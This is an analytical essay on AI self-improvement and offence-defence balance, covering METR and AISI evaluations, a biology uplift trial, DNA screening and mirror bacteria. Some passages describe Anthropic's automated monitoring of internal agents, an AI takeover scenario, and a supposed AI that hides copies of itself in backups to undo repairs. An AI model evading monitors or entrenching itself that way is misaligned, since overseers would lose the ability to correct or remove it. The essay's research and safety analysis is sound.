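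The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into categories, with 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and separate Claude models rated how automated it was on a scale devised by Epoch AI. This is more systematic than asking staff for their impressions, but it relies on Anthropic's own product to assess how much that product contributes.

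Even if the 26 percent figure is accurate, it would not imply a large acceleration. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26 percent of researchers' time and now take none, research would go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, unless Claude also sped up the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also notes that AI companies may need more automation just to maintain their present pace.

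Anthropic's statements about speed were more modest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it had doubled the speed. Staff had earlier estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that the gain was equivalent to staff working about 1.55 times as fast. People can easily overestimate such gains because they notice when a program takes an hour to write instead of a day, but forget the week they spent waiting for an experiment.

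A newer estimate is somewhat higher. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR studied Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI. This account is second-hand and deserves some caution, but it is compatible with Anthropic's statement in August, because the part of the speedup attributed to AI is less than a doubling.

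Progress can also accelerate without self-improvement. Epoch AI found that its index of general capability began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It began almost a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Faster progress is therefore weak evidence of recursive self-improvement unless researchers can show what caused it.

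### When improvement would sustain itself

A twofold speedup could be a single gain or the start of a runaway process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what separates the two. They describe a loop in which better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model adds to research effort, and that effort produces still better algorithms. Progress becomes self-sustaining if

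return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. If the product is above one, progress keeps speeding up even if the company hires nobody and buys no more chips. Progress slows down when the product is below one, unless the company keeps adding people and chips.

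Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They set the last term at 6.5, using Epoch AI's data on capability and training compute, so the middle term must exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model that scores one point higher on Epoch AI's index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

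To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. They assume that research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, though they think this is very likely too high. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded. Redwood Research's guess of a 1.55-fold rise would give less than 3 percent. Both figures are below the threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

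The margin is less secure than it looks, because recent gains could have been faster than the average over all 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would average 19 percent a point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

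Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them need almost none. The total falls by about half, then stops falling until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI helps most where a computer can check the result quickly.

They also think AI progress could accelerate in software and mathematics while AI remains much less useful in most of the economy. That would limit economic growth, but it would do less to limit attacks. A computer can also check whether a software exploit works, so hacking ability might increase sharply while productivity statistics barely change.

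*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), published the same month, makes a more alarming forecast. It predicts that AI will automate most AI research, and possibly all of it, within a few years, after which years of progress might take months or less. This is compatible with the finding that the loop is currently too weak, because Cunningham and colleagues also think that it is strengthening and might cross the threshold in the near future.

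### Research without a score to maximize

Most tests of how well AI agents do research give them a number to improve, such as the time it takes to train a small model. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

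They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but showed poor judgment about what to investigate. One planned to explore its options for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half of their credit. When AI reviewers criticized the design of a study, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

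Before the experiment, the researchers asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The collaborators' median estimate was a 30 percent chance that the agents would write an acceptable paper, so the rejections were not very surprising. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The experiment is evidence that the agents lacked research judgment and that experts underestimated the agents' technical skill.

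Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the study, acknowledge that their known position on self-improvement could have influenced it. They published the reviews and logs so others could check them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when it repeated one of the projects, so the failures are less likely to come from a fault in one company's model. But both companies have since released stronger models.

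It is also unclear how much AI progress requires this kind of research. AI as Normal Technology says agents may bring faster progress on narrow, verifiable tasks, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect that to produce an explosion. They appeal to Amdahl's law, under which the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If AI makes three quarters of the work 100 times faster, the whole process runs less than four times as fast, but if it does the same for 99 percent of the work, the process runs about 50 times as fast.

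The same law can therefore support a warning as well as a reassurance. Removing the last few bottlenecks could matter much more than removing the earlier ones, and both sides would expect modest gains now, before AI can do the whole job. If frontier progress depends on research judgment, AI's poor judgment is the bottleneck to watch, and nobody has shown how long it will last.

### Longer tasks and less time to respond

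METR measures AI progress by the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its January 2026 table gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Task length doubled about every seven months on average from 2019, but about every four months more recently.

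The table shows how long it would take to go from 16 hours to longer tasks if doubling continued at a steady rate.

| Doubling time | To a month's work (167 hours) | To a year's work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, the longer-term average | 24 months | 49 months |
| 4 months, the recent pace | 14 months | 28 months |
| 2 months, if the recent pace doubled | 7 months | 14 months |

These are extrapolations, and the tasks are tidier than most real work. A 50 percent success rate is useless to a hospital that needs the right answer every time. But an attacker can try again, and so can an AI laboratory that can automatically recognize a good result. Unreliability therefore slows ordinary adoption more than it slows attackers or these laboratories.

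A major American regulation often takes six to eight years, which is longer than any entry in the table. Ordinary progress could therefore move faster than legislation even if self-improvement never became self-sustaining. The main danger of a sudden jump is that it could leave too little time for faster responses, such as withdrawing a model, pausing a training run or patching software. Advocates of adaptation would have to rely on these responses if laws came too late.

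### What slow adoption can show

Firms have adopted AI much more gradually. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and by the economist Alex Tabarrok. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

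These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy. They suggest that governments will have time to respond to many effects on jobs and growth, though young workers in exposed occupations may have less time.

The Census figures on AI adoption are little help in predicting an AI takeover, because the AI Futures Project expects the AI companies' own use of AI to matter most. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that when AI systems become superintelligent inside those companies, he expects most people to be working much as they do today. Both the AI Futures Project and advocates of AI as normal technology would therefore predict a low adoption rate, so finding one cannot show which of them is right. The figures are also a poor guide to deliberate attacks, since a terrorist group needs only one capable model. And they leave out armies and police forces, whose use of AI would matter most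 for a permanent seizure of power.

Adoption affects the danger in two ways. Sales help pay for more chips, so slow adoption could eventually slow AI development. A hostile system would also have fewer ways to do harm if people had not put AI in charge of power grids or weapons. Both sides agreed in their joint essay that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems.

A superintelligent system would still need physical power to make a takeover permanent, unless it could get people to act for it. Kokotajlo accepts that gaining this power would take time. In *AI 2027*, building a robot economy takes about a year, because he and his colleagues assumed that superintelligent managers could transform industry roughly five times faster than governments did in the Second World War. He bases that assumption partly on how much faster Elon Musk builds companies than his rivals do,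 which is weak evidence for a forecast about factories, mines and power stations. If they could only double the wartime speed, the build-up would take about two and a half years.

That extra time would help only if people knew they were in danger. In the scenario, governments and investors want the robots because they expect profits and military strength, so they would speed up the takeover while believing they were winning a race.

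### What would change each side's mind

Narayanan and Kapoor would have to reconsider if agents began answering open-ended research questions reliably, across many papers and without a person choosing the direction. A sustained rise in the rate of progress while computing power stayed flat would be stronger evidence against their view, because it would suggest that AI research was overcoming the bottlenecks their argument depends on. They plan to repeat their experiment regularly and would like to involve researchers who disagree with them as "adversarial collaborators".

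The AI Futures Project should become less worried if AI led most of the work at several companies and research still did not go much faster. Some evidence already points that way. A comment on Second Thoughts says that, by the project's own estimate, the speedup in AI research due to AI was only 17 percent as large as it had predicted for that point. Overall progress on its quantitative measures was at 65 percent of the predicted pace, but that figure mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The shortfall in research speed matters because faster research drives the rest of the AI 2027 scenario. It would be less reassuring if the speedup were only a year late.

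Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies run an inexpensive survey, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips, millions of AI researchers might also be held back by a lack of chips. Companies could also publish how much they spend on each input and what share of technical advances comes from AI. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* warns that companies may not want to share such data because it could help competitors.

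The joint essay of November 2025 promised metrics that would show early which of its two futures was unfolding. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of selected essays, which runs to August 2026, includes their own study of AI researchers but no such joint metrics. Their new laboratory, STABL, may produce some. For now, most of the relevant evidence comes from companies that decide for themselves what to measure and publish.

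Even staff at those companies see only a small part of what their agents do. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. Automated monitors checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person.

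Anthropic published its August figures in mid-September, which is quick for a voluntary report. If self-improvement takes years to accelerate, regular reports of this kind should reveal it in time for governments to act, but a burst lasting a few weeks could be over before the next report came out.

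## Can defence hold where one success is enough?

More time to respond is useful only if defenders can do something effective with it. People usually judge the offence-defence balance by averages, such as the cost of an attack compared with the cost of stopping it. These are a poor guide when a single success could be irrecoverable, since even defences that stop 99.9 percent of attempts will probably fail at least once in 1,000 attempts. Banks and hospitals accept worse odds against hackers because they can usually repair the damage. The same odds would be intolerable for a pathogen that nobody could recall once it had spread.

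### What happened with bug-finding tools

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that defenders can absorb a sudden advance comes from software testing. Programmers have long used fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, and symbolic execution engines, which find inputs that reach each part of a program's code. In the essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, they call these tools "superhuman" because the tools find flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone, including criminals, could download them, but they became mainly defensive tools, and people who defend software paid for most of them.

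Defenders benefited more than attackers from automated bug-finding tools because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. A company can run a fuzzer on its own source code for weeks before releasing a program, while an outsider often has only the finished product. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that language models continue decades of work on such tools, so much of the change from unaided to superhuman bug finding has already happened.

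Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that earlier changes did not always go smoothly. When malware first spread from machine to machine, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor think government intervention could plausibly have reduced the harm in that period.

The analogy is strongest for finding flaws and weaker for the rest of an attack. A fuzzer typically reports that a program crashed. Someone still had to work out whether the crash was useful, write code to exploit it, get into a network and move through it without losing access. Few people could do all of that, which gave some protection to organizations that hardly defended themselves. AI systems can now do much of this work.

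### A simulated attack on a company

AISI tests whether a model can carry out those later steps on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and was the first model to finish. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, it succeeded 73 percent of the time.

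In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system of the kind that runs power stations and waterworks.

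Ten attempts is a small sample, so the rise from three successes to six could be partly luck. But an attacker can try more than once. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has a 66 percent chance of at least one success in three tries, and a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time has a 94 percent chance.

Those odds assume that nobody reacts to the first failure. That was true in AISI's simulations, where the networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also began with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses under these conditions, but declined to say whether it could defeat a well-defended one.

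The results are therefore compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about large technology companies and support their worry about everyone else. The weak organizations also have little time to improve. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, it had estimated 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

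### Repairs that arrive faster than people install them

Better bug finding can make a slow organization less safe for a while. Its average backlog of published patches equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time it takes to install each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's suppliers publish two important patches a month and the hospital takes two months to install each. It then has four known security holes on average. If AI raises the flow to 20 patches a month, the hospital will have 40. To get back to four, it would have to install each patch within about six days.

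Fewer flaws should eventually turn up as developers fix the old ones and test new software more thoroughly before release, which is roughly how fuzzers came to help defenders more than attackers. Some machines will never get these fixes because their manufacturers no longer support them. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, doubt that everyone will patch older systems, including those of banks and airlines, fast enough. They think there may be "a few years of constant hacks" before continuous patching becomes normal.

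Project Glasswing helped the makers of widely used software find flaws, but it could not install the fixes on a clinic's computers. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments and companies to pay to protect the organizations that use the software too, by testing the defences of schools, hospitals and utilities with AI and by extending rewards for finding flaws beyond technology companies' products. Most of this work is routine maintenance, and the organizations that need it most have the least money for it.

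### When people can recover from a cyberattack

A few years of constant hacks would be miserable but recoverable. In 2017, malware called NotPetya wiped computers around the world, including most of those at the shipping company Maersk. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in roughly ten days. It could do so because one copy of the data that organized its network had survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the machine offline before the attack. A routine offline backup would have preserved that data without relying on luck.

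Some harm from hacking is permanent for the victims. In 2024, criminals hacked Synnovis, a company that analyses blood tests for London hospitals. One of the hospitals later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. An attack on a power grid could kill many more people, especially if it destroyed large transformers, which are often built to order and can take more than a year to replace. Even then, people in undamaged regions could send food, generators and engineers.

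Recovery becomes doubtful if the attacker keeps control of the systems needed for it. An AI system that had hidden copies of itself in backups, communications networks and the data centres used to investigate it could undo each repair. Maersk's engineers faced malware that had already done its damage and did not react to their repairs. A cyberattack can also be one stage of a worse failure, for example if thieves steal the weights of a model that helps design pathogens. The history of fuzzers gives no direct evidence about either case, because the attackers were people whom defenders could eventually lock out.

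### The trial with 153 beginners

Weaknesses are harder to repair in biology than in software, because defenders cannot send an update to eight billion immune systems. Biology has also been harder for attackers. The best test of whether AI changes that is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together modelled how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and used a virus common in gene therapy. Half had only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models of the time without the usual safety filters.

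In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the group without it. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

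Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. Over the weeks, the AI group lost confidence in its models, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial is weak evidence that AI gives no help, because so few people finished. Before it began, specialists and superforecasters predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results make a very large effect from those models unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

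The study cannot show what newer models would do, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. Participants used AI only during their sessions, after four hours of training, and two fifths of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. A determined group would probably use AI better. But the participants had free use of a laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials or join the tasks into one project, both of which a real attacker would have to do.

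*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the evidence since then. In one study of computer-based tasks, beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. On another set of tests, every AI agent did better than the median expert, including at getting designs past DNA screening. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI mainly helps with digital work and that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier, although according to one analysis they cite, this barrier is overstated. As of September 2026, they knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested.

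Across the two groups in the trial, nine beginners finished the core tasks in eight weeks, a total that the comparison between the groups can obscure. If, to use invented numbers, 20 groups each have a 5 percent chance of making a weapon, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 percent. If AI multiplies each group's chance by 1.4, to 7 percent, the total rises to 77 percent. If AI instead leaves each group's chance at 5 percent but persuades another 20 groups with the same chance to try, the total rises to 87 percent. A real group's chance would be far lower than 5 percent. A trial that recruits its participants cannot measure how many more people AI would encourage to try.

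### Screening DNA orders

AI instruction is of little use to an attacker who can't get the necessary DNA, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor include DNA screening among their downstream defences. The United States government replaced its 2024 screening standards on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the new policy came 15 months after the deadline in President Trump's order. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

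Under the policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and screen all but the shortest orders with software that a federal standards agency, NIST, has tested. Benchtop machines, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorized. An institution can lose its federal funding for up to five years over a violation. NTI, which campaigns for stronger biosecurity, considers this a real improvement on the earlier standards, which relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

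The policy leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut competitors that do. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a DNA company, asks Congress to regulate his industry, arguing that one careless supplier can undo everyone else's work. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would also cover private orders. Neither it nor a similar House bill had passed when NTI wrote in November. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

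Even if the campaigners met their own goals, some suppliers would still accept dangerous orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for the trial with beginners. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen orders, and 90 percent of providers to recognize dangerous ones in realistic tests. If exactly 80 percent screen and 90 percent of those recognize the danger, 72 percent of suppliers would refuse a dangerous order. An attacker who tried five suppliers at random would have an 81 percent chance of finding at least one that accepted.

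Reporting can matter more than refusal. If the first refusal led the police to the attacker, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 81 percent to 28 percent, because there would be no second order. The new American policy has screening systems report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. Many flagged orders will come from honest scientists, however, so the benefit depends on investigators who can quickly tell them from attackers. Monrad and colleagues also want outsiders to remain uncertain about suppliers' defences, so that an attacker can't identify the weak ones.

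Attackers and defenders compete over DNA screening much as they do over software flaws. Researchers showed that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that existing screening often missed them. Chan and colleagues report that the researchers disclosed the weakness privately and that revised methods detected far more of the altered designs. This fits the pattern Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which defenders use attackers' tools first and fix the flaws they find. But a DNA supplier that misses a dangerous order may not get another chance, whereas a software company can usually fix a missed flaw after the first break-in. Monrad and colleagues concede that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then spend their money elsewhere.

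### Clean air in ordinary buildings

Clean air, which d/acc relies on for biological defence, would help even after screening had missed an order. To succeed, the attacker would still have to make and release a pathogen that could spread in filtered and ventilated buildings.

In 2023, the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended aiming for at least five changes of clean air an hour in occupied rooms, and the engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for controlling airborne infection. Neither by itself obliges the owner of an existing building to do anything. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office estimated that about 41 percent of American school districts needed to update or replace heating, ventilation and cooling systems in at least half of their schools. Such districts have to find money for basic equipment before they can reach a higher standard.

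The investment is useful even if AI never helps anyone make a pathogen, because clean air also reduces ordinary colds and influenza. But clean air has to reach most of the places where people infect one another, including buses and homes.

### Mirror life

Some biological dangers might defeat all of these defences. Mirror life may be one. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. None exists, but Chan and colleagues report that chemists have made mirror versions of proteins, nucleic acids and parts of the machinery that cells use to copy and read nucleic acids.

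In December 2024, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 co-authors warned in Science that mirror bacteria could be uniquely dangerous. Immune systems recognize and destroy germs partly through molecules that fit together, and many of these would not fit a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microscopic predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check also rely on molecules that fit, and many of those would not fit either. Adamala and her co-authors could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Their warning is more persuasive because several of them had worked towards mirror cells and were arguing against their own research.

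They also doubted that countermeasures would be enough. Doctors might be able to treat some patients with specially designed antibiotics, but nobody could treat every forest, farm and wild animal. Features that confined the bacteria to a laboratory might fail, or someone might remove them. Filters and masks would help little against an organism that also lived in soil and infected crops. Buterin has acknowledged that his arguments about filters and vaccines don't cover such an organism. An accident could also release the bacteria, even if nobody planned an attack.

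Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and parts of the warning may be wrong. Such a bacterium might struggle to feed itself because so many of the molecules around it would have the wrong form, though Adamala and her co-authors thought some could find enough to live on. They judged that making one was at least a decade away, which gives scientists an unusually long adaptation buffer, and they proposed using it for prevention. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders not fund the work, unless compelling evidence emerges that it would be safe.

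The proposal is narrow and would still let chemists make mirror molecules, which are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. It is harder to decide how close to a living cell researchers should go. A mirror ribosome, the machine a cell uses to make proteins, could produce such medicines cheaply, but it would also remove one of the obstacles to making a mirror organism. Scientists have continued to discuss these limits, including at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. The call of December 2024 created a norm that researchers and funders can follow, but no authority can punish someone who ignores it.

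Mirror life shows that prevention can target one technology without the broad controls that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. Restricting work towards mirror bacteria is precautionary, which is one of their marks of an extraordinary intervention, but the restriction would fall on the people who might cause the harm and would not bypass a legislature. Little would be lost, because no industry sells mirror bacteria and only a few skilled laboratories could make progress towards them. Marchant and Stevens recommended precaution for this kind of case.

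A similar agreement on advanced AI would be much harder to reach. Many companies earn money from each step towards more capable systems, and the dangerous step may look like the others. The norm on mirror life could also erode. Experts cited by Chan and colleagues predict that AI may help overcome some of the remaining technical obstacles, although existing models have little data on mirror molecules to learn from. If a small team could one day do what now takes several laboratories and a large budget, a voluntary norm would no longer be enough. Governments would do better to write binding rules while there are still few people to object.

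### What would settle the question

For cyberattacks, a good test would pit AI attackers against networks whose defenders also use AI. AISI is developing simulations with active defences, which should show whether Mythos Preview's successors succeed only against unmonitored networks. Regulators could also publish how long hospitals and utilities take to install important security patches and to restore service after an attack. If both times fell while attackers' tools improved, that would suggest the precedent of the fuzzers holds for weak organizations as well as strong ones. These measurements would not show whether people could evict a far more capable AI system from the machines they needed for recovery.

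For AI-assisted weapons, researchers could repeat the trial with current models and include people with some training, whom Chan and colleagues expect to benefit more than complete beginners. At success rates like those in 2025, they would need roughly 700 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6 to 12 percent. Easier tasks or a longer trial would require fewer. NIST's planned tests of suppliers could show how often dangerous orders get through, if the testers also try companies outside the federal scheme. For clean air, the useful measures are the reduction in infection spread in improved buildings compared with similar ones nearby, and the share of buildings improved.

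Mirror life allows no final test of this kind, because making the organism would create the danger. Scientists can still study how immune systems react to isolated mirror molecules, and the results could strengthen the warning or show that it was exaggerated. Until the evidence is much better, the case for not making mirror bacteria depends on how bad the outcome could be and how little anyone would lose by waiting.
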